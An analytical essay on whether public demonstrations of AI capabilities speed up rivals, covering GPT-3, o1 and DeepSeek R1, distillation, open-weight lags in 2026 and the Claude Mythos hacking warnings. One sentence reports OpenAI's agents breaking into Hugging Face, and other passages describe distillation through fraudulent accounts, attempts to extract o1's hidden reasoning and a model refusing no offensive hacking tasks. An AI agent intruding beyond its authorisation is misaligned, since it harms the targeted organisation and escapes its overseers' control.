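For most groups the largest obstacle was money for chips. Computing made up an estimated 87% of the combined cost of computing and salaries. Cottier put GPT-3's final training run at $12 million and that of Meta's OPT-175B at $1.7 million, a difference due mostly to Meta's newer chips. Including failed runs and preliminary experiments, the totals were about $49 million and $6 million. EleutherAI planned a full-sized copy but couldn't get enough chips, and stopped at 20 billion parameters. Cottier estimated that by May 2022 a leading laboratory could have matched GPT-3 for about $2 million. A team of four with two years' experience between them would have needed about $10 million, since less expert teams waste more runs.

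Cottier found no government laboratory that had built such a model on its own. The French state paid for more than $3 million of BLOOM's computing, and state-backed institutes supported several projects in China. He took this as a sign that governments prefer to sponsor people who already know how to build these models.

The proof that scaling worked therefore helped most the laboratories that already had everything else they needed. It gave everyone else a reason to look for money, and they then waited for cheaper chips and better shared code.

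### Copying o1 without its reasoning

When OpenAI showed o1 on 12 September 2024, it disclosed much less. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of working before it answers, and o1 did this well enough to solve problems that earlier models could not. On the AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, GPT-4o averaged 12% and o1 averaged 74%. OpenAI released a weaker version, o1-preview, immediately and the full model in December. It published no paper on the method. It showed users only a summary of the working, partly to protect its competitive advantage, and warned some who tried to extract the rest.

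OpenAI still gave rivals a few clues about where to use their computing power. It reported that it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever led to good ones. It also published graphs showing that o1's scores rose with more of this training and with more time to think.

| Date | Model | Days after o1-preview | AIME score |
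|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview (OpenAI) | 0 | 44.6% |
| 20 November 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview (DeepSeek) | 69 | 52.5% |
| 28 November 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview (Alibaba) | 77 | 50.0% |
| 5 December 2024 | o1 (OpenAI) | 84 | 79.2% |
| 20 January 2025 | R1 (DeepSeek) | 130 | 79.8% |
| 20 January 2025 | Kimi k1.5 (Moonshot AI) | 130 | 77.5% |

The scores come from the developers' own announcements. A year's AIME has only 30 problems, so small differences in score are not meaningful. On other tests, R1 matched o1 or scored slightly lower.

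Many early imitators guessed wrong about the method. Some thought o1 must search through a branching tree of possible steps, as chess programs do, and another Alibaba team built a model, Marco-o1, that worked this way. DeepSeek reported that it had tried both tree search and rewarding each correct step, and that neither worked well at scale.

A simpler method worked. DeepSeek trained its general model, V3, on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. The training rewarded correct final answers in the right format but did not prescribe how to reach them. This version, R1-Zero, saw no examples of human reasoning, yet its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71% during training. Its written reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek made R1 by training on a few thousand clear examples before repeating the reinforcement learning.

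The 130-day lag exaggerates DeepSeek's speed, because its researchers had published GRPO, the algorithm they used, in February 2024, seven months before o1. Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, said after reading the R1 paper that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. But DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot all presented reasoning models within two weeks of one another in November, which would be a strange coincidence if o1 had played no part. The most likely explanation is that some teams already had the necessary tools, and o1 led them to put far more computing power into an approach they had been trying at a small scale.

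DeepSeek, unlike OpenAI, published both its method and R1's weights. Four days later, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, reported that it had used about $30 of computing to reproduce the same effect in a very small model trained on an arithmetic game. The model came nowhere near matching R1, but the team had a published method to work from, while the imitators of o1 had spent months on wrong guesses about OpenAI's.

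### What R1 showed about cost

R1 was itself a demonstration, mainly of low price. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens (word fragments) of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings by the research group Epoch AI, describes R1 as rivalling o1 at 30 times lower cost.

Many commentators put R1's cost at $5.6 million and compared it with the billions that American companies were spending. That figure was DeepSeek's estimate for the final training run of V3, and it left out salaries, earlier experiments and chip purchases. DeepSeek later put the extra cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in January 2025 that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older at a good deal lower cost, and that this was roughly in line with the cost of a given ability falling about fourfold a year.

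Investors did not react to DeepSeek's R1 until a week after its release on 20 January. DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's American download chart the following weekend, and on Monday 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The fall wiped out almost $600 billion of its market value, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. As with GPT-3, the reaction came after ordinary people could try the model. Investors reasoned that if models were so cheap to train, their makers would need fewer chips.

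The companies that buy the chips did not draw the same conclusion. Meta kept to its newly announced plan to spend $60 billion to $65 billion in 2025, and within two weeks Alphabet and Amazon announced large spending increases. By the summer Nvidia's shares were at a new high. In the earlier model, a lower cost C lets in more entrants but gives the leaders no reason to stop.

Rivals did react in their products. Sam Altman called R1 impressive for its price and said OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released o3-mini, a cheaper reasoning model, on 31 January, but this is doubtful evidence of a reaction because three days before R1 appeared, Altman had already promised o3-mini within a couple of weeks. A week after that release, OpenAI began showing users more of its models' reasoning, which looks like a response to R1, whose reasoning anyone could read.

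A model can also match another on tests but be less useful in practice. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but think the open-weight models of summer 2026 can do much of the coding that made Anthropic rich. "Nobody" is surely too strong, but if they are broadly right, R1 moved markets more because of what people inferred from it than because of anything it did.

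### Did the followers copy the leader's answers?

Distillation is a rival explanation for these short lags. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. In November 2024 a group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University trained an existing model on tens of thousands of solutions obtained from o1, and reported that the result beat o1-preview on the AIME. DeepSeek used R1's answers in the same way to improve six smaller models, which it also released.

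On 29 January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek, but it did not publish the evidence. In the version of its paper that Nature published that September, DeepSeek said that it had not trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

Distillation explains V3's abilities better than it explains R1's reasoning. OpenAI had hidden o1's chain of thought, which a copier would have needed most, and R1-Zero's reasoning improved without any examples to copy. Copying OpenAI's outputs, even accidentally from the web, could have saved DeepSeek some effort in giving V3 its general knowledge and fluency.

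In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, had put more than 16 million queries to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on distillation, and that Anthropic strengthened its defences in October. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* attributes the speed of one of them, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), to the company's skill. Z.ai's staff have worked on the same family of models since 2021, including GLM-130B, the early model that followed GPT-3.

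If Chinese models fall further behind after companies block distillation, that could mean distillation had helped them keep up, but it could also reflect a shortage of chips. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. In the same weeks that companies strengthened their defences, the US government tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases because it lacks chips.

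Distillation also requires that outsiders be able to query the model. If a laboratory announced a result but let nobody use the model, its rivals would learn that the result was possible but would have no outputs to train on.

### The gap in 2026

Recent measurements compare whole classes of model instead of following one capability. Most look at open-weight models, because anyone can test them and because their developers are mostly followers. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses the simplest formula:

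gap = D − T,

where D is the release date of the follower's model and T is the earliest date on which any company's closed model scored at least as well. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, of June 2026, matched GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released 3.4 months earlier. Both scored about 51 on a widely used index, while the best closed model stood at 60. The formula ignores that difference, because nobody can date a match that hasn't happened yet. A sudden leap by the leader leaves the measured lag unchanged at first, and it grows only as the months pass without a reply.

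Epoch AI published a more careful estimate in May 2026. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. It compared the models on its own index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests). Because index scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times on random resamplings of the test results, and it counted the open-weight model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of them.

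The average lag was four months, or six if the follower had to score strictly higher. The gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took eight and a half months to make that improvement, so four months seems to understate the lag. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, below the 153.5 of a Google model from the previous November. By the stricter measure, it was at least five months behind at release.

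Epoch AI gives two more reasons why the true gap may be wider. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. Leading companies also keep some of their best models to themselves, so those models are missing from the index even though the companies may already be using them.

In hacking, open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AISI in July 2026. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, ranging from those a technically minded novice could do to those that need ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also had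 models try to break into simulated company networks without help. On one network, where the attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older.

AISI trusts its short-task results more than those from its simulated networks, because it has fewer networks and a model may fail on one for lack of hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long task. The networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so neither result shows what the models could do to a well-defended company. AISI also warns that its figures don't predict how soon open-weight models will match the gains that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

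Other testers broadly agree. CAISI, the American centre, judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to a model from December 2025 and, in hacking, to one from February 2026. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the next version, GLM-5.3, was still some way behind the frontier on an Epoch hacking index. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reported that by 3 December one new open-weight model was about three months behind and another almost six.

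| Measurement | What the testers compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many benchmarks, averaged over five months | 4 months (6 on the strict test) |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 on a general index, at release | 3.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 on its overall tests | About 6 months |
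| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on a hacking index | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon Ergo | 93 and 177 days |

These numbers don't form a trend, because each group used different tests and a different rule for what counted as a match. In all of them, though, followers trail by months rather than years. The gap between countries may be larger than the gap between open and closed models. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

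### How much of this is the existence proof?

None of the 2026 figures measures a demonstration effect. A company that knew nothing about its competitors' results would still stay about four months behind the leaders if it used the same published methods and always had the computing power they had four months earlier. We would therefore expect a short, steady lag whether followers learned a great deal from demonstrations or nothing at all.

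GPT-3 and o1 are more informative because each surprised at least some capable rivals. Cottier's figure of six months for GPT-3 is the best available estimate of how much time a demonstration saved them. It is an upper bound on the effect of knowing that such a model was possible, since OpenAI had also published the method. OpenAI hid the method for o1, and no one has made a comparable estimate. DeepSeek's earlier work on GRPO suggests that it might have reached something like R1 without o1, perhaps some months later.

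A proof's effect depends on the chips and methods available to rivals, even though it looks minor beside them. In the earlier worked example, a rival joined only if it thought the goal more than 60% likely to be feasible. If published methods raise its chance of success from 0.5 to 0.75 and cheaper chips halve the cost, that threshold falls to 20%, and a rival that thought the goal only 20% likely to be feasible is on the point of joining without any demonstration. When chips and expertise are very scarce, as they were for EleutherAI in 2021, a rival can't act on a proof. A demonstration changes the most decisions between these extremes, when several groups could afford the attempt but aren't convinced it would work.

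For the companies in the tables above, that middle range now probably covers only specific abilities that nobody has demonstrated. Before September 2024, it included the idea that rewarding correct answers on a large scale would teach a model to reason.

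## What followed the published warnings about Claude Mythos's hacking ability?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release. The company said the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and could build working attacks on such flaws by itself. Instead of releasing it, Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access so that they could repair important software before attackers had equally capable models. Apple, Google and Microsoft were among the first partners, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, and Anthropic set aside $100 million in free use of the model.

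The Mythos warnings are the closest recent case to a state lab warning the public about its own model. Rivals learned what Mythos Preview could do, but they couldn't query it or download it. They did get one clue about the method. According to *Claude Mythos*, a survey of Chinese reactions by the newsletter ChinaTalk, Anthropic said that some of the hacking skill came from general improvements to the model, not deliberate training. A developer who believed this could expect to reach the same ability by continuing its ordinary work.

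Unlike a state lab, Anthropic had a product to sell. A warning that a product is too powerful for the public also advertises it, so outsiders had reason to want an independent assessment.

### What AISI measured

Britain's AISI had early access to the model, and by 15 April ministers were quoting its results. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes AISI's two kinds of test. In one, capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to break into a small, deliberately weak system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. No model had completed an expert-level challenge before April 2025, and Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts. *That Mythos Moment*, a client briefing by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, described its results on these challenges as very good but not wildly out of line with those of other recent models.

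The gap was larger on the 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which AISI later used to test open-weight models. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Ten attempts is a small sample, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The model was also still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might do better.

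Mythos Preview failed on AISI's other network, a simulated industrial site called Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the office systems, so AISI learned little about how it would handle industrial equipment. Since neither network had defenders, AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it initial access.

In May AISI published results for a newer version of the same model, which finished the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The rise from three successes to six on the 32-step attack could be luck, but no model had finished Cooling Tower before. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reported that Anthropic's partners also had the newer version, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) says they got it on 7 April. If that date is right, AISI's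 first report understated the abilities of the model that Anthropic was warning about.

### How far it was ahead of the trend

AI models were already getting better at hacking before Mythos Preview, so only changes beyond that trend can be attributed to a demonstration. AISI tracks the length of hacking task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that the best models complete 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that its estimate of how long this length takes to double fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also released in April, were well above even the faster trend.

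AISI could not measure how far above the earlier trend Mythos Preview was, because its tasks were not hard enough to find the model's limit. Only six tasks in the set take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even though AISI had capped its budget at a low 2.5 million tokens. AISI also did not know whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a steeper trend.

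Epoch AI's measure was better because it combined about fifteen benchmarks, some of them harder and newer. Epoch estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval of three to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five months).

Those benchmarks mostly measure how well a model builds an attack on a flaw that somebody has already found. The evidence for a leap in finding flaws, which is a separate skill, is weaker. The number of serious flaws disclosed by 21 organisations, many of them with access to Mythos Preview, was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just given its partners up to $100 million of free computing to look for flaws, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of them. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring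 data, were already using several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, and the lead developer saw no evidence that it worked better than the earlier tools.

Other testers saw more of a difference. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox with the model's help, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found, according to R&D World (2026). The security company XBOW found that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, but also that a GPT-5.5 agent given more time often did as well or better for less money.

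The sceptics were partly right. Yann LeCun dismissed the reaction as "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could do similar things. The start-up AISLE claimed that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw is probably easier than finding it. Sam Altman complained of "fear-based marketing", according to Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance between AI safety narratives*, but he runs Anthropic's main competitor and was restricting some of his own models. Other critics recalled that in 2019 OpenAI had called GPT-2 too dangerous to release.

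Some comparisons that made Mythos Preview look ordinary were also unfair to it. Epoch AI points out that testers sometimes used an earlier, weaker version of the model, or benchmarks on which GPT-5.5 was already close to the maximum score. I think the claim that Mythos Preview is ordinary holds for finding flaws but not for building attacks, where its lead of several months has held up in every check so far.

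### Defenders, ministers and the White House

Within days of the warnings, the Bank of England, the Treasury and two other British bodies began urgent talks about the risk to banks, and the US Treasury Secretary and the Federal Reserve chair reportedly called in the heads of major banks, according to Stephenson Harwood.

On 15 April two British ministers wrote to business leaders that AISI had found Mythos substantially better at attacking computer systems than any other model it had tested (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *AI cyber threats*). They asked companies to discuss the threat at board level, get a basic security certificate and sign up for the government's free warning service, none of which was new advice. They also wrote that AI's capabilities were now doubling every four months instead of every eight. But AISI had already seen most of that acceleration in February, before Mythos Preview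 was public, and in May it still declined to call the latest jump a trend.

Ofcom, the communications regulator, wrote to operators of essential services the following week and also relied on AISI. It described the model as "incrementally more capable" than earlier ones, whereas the ministers had written "substantially". It urged operators to keep investing in cyber defence. At a government conference that month, Jarvis asked AI companies to help build systems that find and fix flaws automatically, according to Health Tech World's *AI companies urged to work with UK government on national cyber defence* (2026).

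OpenAI expanded its own program for vetted defenders, Trusted Access for Cyber, on 14 April, and later limited a hacking-focused version of GPT-5.5 to approved partners. By June, the two leading American AI companies were both restricting access to their strongest hacking models.

The White House responded later but went further. On 2 June President Trump signed an order that asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before other trusted partners get them. Participation is voluntary, and officials decide which models the order covers partly by using a classified test of hacking ability. A week later Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of the same model with safeguards against hacking. On 12 June the government barred foreign nationals from using either, and Anthropic took both offline for everyone. In late June OpenAI, at the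 administration's request, limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 government-approved customers, according to Gorge News Center.

Officials lifted the order on Fable 5 after Anthropic added safeguards, and OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to the public in July. Mythos stayed limited to some trusted American organisations (The Indian Express).

David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of technology advisers, complained on a podcast that Amodei had come to Washington in April, "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon" and got everyone worried. Sacks conceded that there was some truth in the claim. Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert, thought the June order on Fable had no factual basis. He had reviewed Amazon's research on Fable and found no risk that other public models, including Chinese ones, didn't already pose. His objection doesn't apply to the evidence about Mythos.

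### A "Chinese Mythos"

Claude is not officially available in China, but the Chinese AI world follows it closely, and the first reactions appeared within days. ChinaTalk reported slightly grudging respect and found few people who doubted Anthropic's claims. A contributor to the technology outlet GeekPark defended the decision to withhold the model.

A writer for its sister publication Founder Park was gloomier. He imagined Amodei collecting "protection money" from companies that wanted their software checked first. He also argued that Chinese companies should stop assuming they would soon catch up, because they had relied partly on distillation and could not distill a model that its developer kept private. Another commentator thought the price was the more important news. Anthropic planned to charge its partners $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, which suggested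 that AI need not keep getting cheaper.

These writers' belief that such a model was feasible, p in the earlier investment threshold, was already high. They were bothered by being shut out of it, and the announcement changed their estimate of the value of having such a model at home.

Zhou Hongyi made that argument in public on 24 June. He founded 360 Security Technology, one of China's best-known security companies, and sits on the country's top political advisory body. At a conference in Beijing, he presented Tulongfeng, a tool that searches for software flaws, which he called "China's version of Mythos", and Yitianzhen, a tool that automates defence.

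Zhou argued that China needed its own deterrent. According to The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos*, he called Mythos the equivalent of a nuclear weapon in cyberspace and said nuclear war had never happened because both sides could retaliate. He also warned of "one-way transparency", in which Americans could scan Chinese systems for flaws while Chinese companies had nothing comparable. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reported his complaint that China had been left out of Project Glasswing and could not even glimpse the model.

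The nuclear analogy is loose because a missile still works after the enemy learns that it exists, while a software flaw stops being useful once somebody repairs it. A country therefore can't display its stock of flaws to frighten anyone without losing it. The complaint about transparency is stronger and doesn't depend on the analogy, because an organisation that can search its own software for flaws as well as its enemies can will be safer whether or not it deters them. Either way, Zhou's speech fits the case described earlier, in which a rival's success makes second place more valuable.

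His evidence was thin. 360 said that Tulongfeng had found 3,432 flaws, of which the Chinese authorities had confirmed 105, or about 3%. Reuters could not verify either number, according to The Straits Times' *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and 360 published no benchmark results. A count of flaws also means little unless readers know how serious the flaws are and how long the search took.

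Zhou admitted that Chinese models were still 20% to 30% behind in basic ability. To compensate, he surrounded a weaker model with the company's security expertise, automated tools and databases of known flaws. He compared the American approach to raising a genius hacker and his own to organising a professional team. His approach is reasonable, since AISI and XBOW both found that results depend on the budget and tools around a model as well as on the model itself. But it also makes Tulongfeng a different kind of product from Mythos, so calling it a Mythos was mostly marketing.

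Jie Tang, the Tsinghua University professor who founded Z.ai, made a more useful forecast. He estimated that a Chinese model of the Mythos class would arrive before the first quarter of 2027, at most about nine months after Anthropic's announcement.

### Z.ai's answer

Tang's own company came close to Mythos within two months of 360's launch with GLM-5.2, released in mid-June to some excitement. Sivesind (2026) wrote in *Alert* that it performed in roughly the same range as Mythos at finding flaws in code that testers had pointed it to. CAISI's broader tests, however, put its hacking ability level with Opus 4.6, the model that Mythos Preview had beaten by six steps on AISI's network. Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July. In a CAISI evaluation, it scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks, ahead of GLM-5.2.

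On 14 August, 129 days after Anthropic's announcement, Z.ai presented GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had trained the model on hacking tasks in controlled environments. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, compared Z.ai's scores with those for Mythos 5. Anthropic ran its own comparison in September, and The Straits Times reported the result in *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

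| Test | Tester | GLM-5.3 | Mythos |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (confirming flaws in code) | Z.ai | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (building attacks) | Z.ai | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-building tasks completed in two hours | Z.ai | 105 | 181 |
| Attack-building tasks completed in six hours | Z.ai | 130 | 247 |
| Attempts that produced a working attack | Anthropic | 12% | 14% |

Z.ai's narrow win on CyberGym means almost nothing, because Epoch AI had judged in June that the best models were already close to the test's maximum score. Mythos 5 was far ahead on ExploitBench and the timed tasks. In Anthropic's own test, however, the two models were nearly level. The tests differ, and neither company is a neutral judge of the other. The US standards agency NIST put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems, a smaller gap than ExploitBench and the timed tasks suggest but a larger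 one than Anthropic's test suggests.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reported in October that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once. That was the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar test. Irregular also examined successful runs in which GLM-5.3 found flaws in public software. In roughly 80% of them, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. Some of its apparent skill at finding flaws may therefore come from remembering the code.

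A test published on 23 November avoided that problem by planting flaws in newly written web applications. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws per run and GLM-5.3 found 86%, matching or beating five commercial models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. DeepSeek's model cost 81 cents per confirmed flaw, against about $10 to $32 for the commercial ones, although these prices leave out part of the cost of a full scan. The test did not include Mythos.

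By December 2026, Chinese models had roughly caught up with Mythos at finding flaws, where it had never been far ahead, but were still some months behind at building attacks. Tang's forecast looks reasonable on that evidence.

### What was already under way

OpenAI can't have trained GPT-5.5, the closest American rival to Mythos Preview, in response to the warning, because the two models came out in the same month. GPT-5.5 finished AISI's 32-step attack in three of ten attempts, as many as Mythos Preview had managed in the first test. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported AISI's conclusion that hacking ability was increasingly a by-product of progress in autonomy and programming.

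Z.ai's work on hacking also began earlier. The version before GLM-5.2 had beaten Opus 4.6 on a security firm's private test of finding and exploiting flaws the firm had discovered in real systems (*Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*). People alleged that Z.ai had trained that version on Opus 4.6's answers. If so, Z.ai had been learning from Anthropic's products well before Anthropic announced anything about Mythos. GLM-5.3 used the same underlying model as GLM-5.2, with longer and more varied training on top.

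360 needed only 78 days, which is too short to build a security product from scratch. The company already sold security software to businesses and the government and had its own databases and experts. Zhou may have given an existing project a new name and a more ambitious purpose.

The lag is more puzzling. Based on AISI's July estimate of the gap in hacking, an open-weight match for an April model would have been expected between August and November even without a warning, and GLM-5.3 came at the early end of that range. However, Mythos Preview had jumped about seven months ahead of the old trend, so Z.ai's lag should have grown if the company had continued on its earlier path. It stayed at about four months.

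Something therefore helped Z.ai speed up, possibly the Mythos demonstration. Z.ai might have seen from Mythos how valuable hacking skill had become and put more of its computing power into training for it. Anthropic says it had got some of that skill without trying. But GLM-5.3 may have benefited from the same general progress that put GPT-5.5 above the trend, and from answers copied from American models. I would guess that the warning brought Z.ai's work forward by weeks or a few months, but the evidence is also compatible with no effect.

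Anthropic's announcement also led to new tests, because the company had found existing public ones too easy for Mythos Preview. Within about a month, academics had produced ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and Anthropic worked with them to score its model on both. Z.ai then used ExploitBench to show how close it had come to Mythos Preview. A public score on a hard test shows competitors what is possible and gives them a target, and they can measure their progress towards it without access to the leading model.

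The clearest imitation of Anthropic was the way Z.ai released its model. It gave selected partners early access and, in language close to Anthropic's, promised to widen the group "through a consistent and responsible process". It also offered to check open-source projects for flaws and held back the model's weights for two weeks of safety testing. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly delayed an open release for safety reasons before.

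Z.ai had therefore copied some of Anthropic's caution along with its claims, but its caution did not last as long. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that anyone could download the model after the delay, while OpenAI and Anthropic still make organisations register for their strongest hacking models. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control what people did with GLM-5.3 once the weights were public. Irregular tested the model on offensive tasks and found that it refused none of them.

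### What AISI's report added

In the earlier worked example, a second tester strengthens a demonstration only if its evidence is independent. AISI ran its own tests and had no product to sell, so its report should have mattered a lot to anyone who suspected Anthropic of exaggerating.

British officials used the report in that way. Ministers and Ofcom could tell businesses that a government body had checked the claim. The report also narrowed the claim by describing how weak the simulated networks were. For a bank or hospital deciding what to do, that was probably more useful than Anthropic's list of discoveries.

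AISI's confirmation seems to have changed little for the people who might build a rival model, since a rival with a high p had little to learn from it. The Chinese commentators quoted above accepted Anthropic's claims almost at once. In published accounts of his speech, Zhou cited Glasswing and the American export ban as evidence and did not mention AISI's scores.

Competitors may have learned more from AISI's tests of GPT-5.5 than from its tests of Mythos Preview. AISI reported that a second company's model could do nearly the same, and that the ability was probably not "a breakthrough specific to one model". This gave other developers a reason to think that they needed no secret technique. In the investment model, this raises s, their chance of success if the goal is feasible. AISI's remark that performance kept rising with the token budget is another small hint of this kind. Neither finding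 explains how to build such a model, and companies with their own hacking benchmarks would have noticed both. A government body that publishes comparisons should still expect competitors to look beyond the headline score.

### The warning or the exclusion?

Anthropic announced the capability and restricted access to it on the same day, so it is almost impossible to tell from the dates whether Chinese companies were reacting to the capability or to being denied access.

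The June export order came later and can't have started Zhou's project, since he presented his tools only 12 days after it. He did use the order to argue that the government wanted a monopoly on the full version of the model, because it would not let foreigners have Fable 5, which he called the "neutered" civilian version. The order changed little for Chinese users, who already had no official access to Claude.

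Still, nearly all of Zhou's arguments for a Chinese Mythos were about who held the weapon. Beijing shared the worry that the United States would use Mythos against China. Just Security had predicted in the spring that this fear would push Chinese companies to keep pace by any means available, and would also give Beijing more reason to negotiate. Zhou's argument would have been much weaker if Chinese defenders had been able to use Mythos. But Anthropic had good reasons to refuse them access. In 2025 it had caught Chinese state-backed hackers using its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations.

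Only countries with companies already near the frontier could respond to being shut out by producing a rival model. European governments were also largely excluded and resented it, but Europe had no comparable product of its own, as The Decoder pointed out in May.

The restrictions also gave companies like Z.ai a commercial opening. Z.ai argued that maintainers of open-source software and small security teams should have the same tools as Glasswing's partners, and it could cite Hugging Face as an example. When OpenAI's agents broke into that AI company in July, safeguards prevented American models from helping with the investigation, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2. A finding about what AI can do could not have created this demand alone, because it arose from the American models' refusal to do the work. Meanwhile, Chinese officials were meeting with Chinese technology companies to discuss limiting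 foreign access to their best models.

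## Would a government lab's result set off the same scramble as ChatGPT?

A state lab's announcement of a dangerous capability would probably resemble the Claude Mythos case more than the ChatGPT one. After OpenAI opened ChatGPT to everyone, companies around the world rushed to sell something similar. Anthropic let only chosen partners use Mythos, and the loudest demands for a rival came from people who feared what its owners could do with it.

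| | ChatGPT, 2022 | A state lab's likely result |
|---|---|---|
| What it proves | The public wants a chatbot | A model can do a particular difficult or dangerous thing |
| Who can use the model | Almost anyone with an internet connection | Officials and selected partners, unless the lab releases the weights |
| Who is watching most closely | Rival companies and their investors | Defence ministries, security agencies and their suppliers |
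| Where the responding money comes from | Company profits and venture funds | Public budgets |
| How fast the money can move | Hours for share prices, weeks for new products | A year or more, or weeks in an emergency |

Investors would learn much less about who would pay from a report that a model can break into hardened networks than they did from ChatGPT's success. But a defence ministry doesn't need customers. Its V in the investment threshold used earlier is mostly the harm it hopes to prevent or threaten, so it may already want the capability badly and doubt only that anyone can build it.

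The public reaction to GPT-3 and to DeepSeek's R1 came after ordinary people could try them. A lab that judged its model dangerous would keep it from the public, and outsiders would have only a report to judge it by. A state lab that released its model's weights, as the Genesis Mission's partners plan to, could expect a reaction closer to R1's.

Some of the officials who read the report would already believe in a race. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) models this belief as a game between two states. Each state gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing then scores higher whatever the other state does, so a government that accepted these numbers would race with or without a demonstration. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the numbers because racing adds catastrophic risks that fall on the winner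 too, and they argue that one state's conduct influences whether the other races. If they are right, some governments are still undecided, and an official result could sway them.

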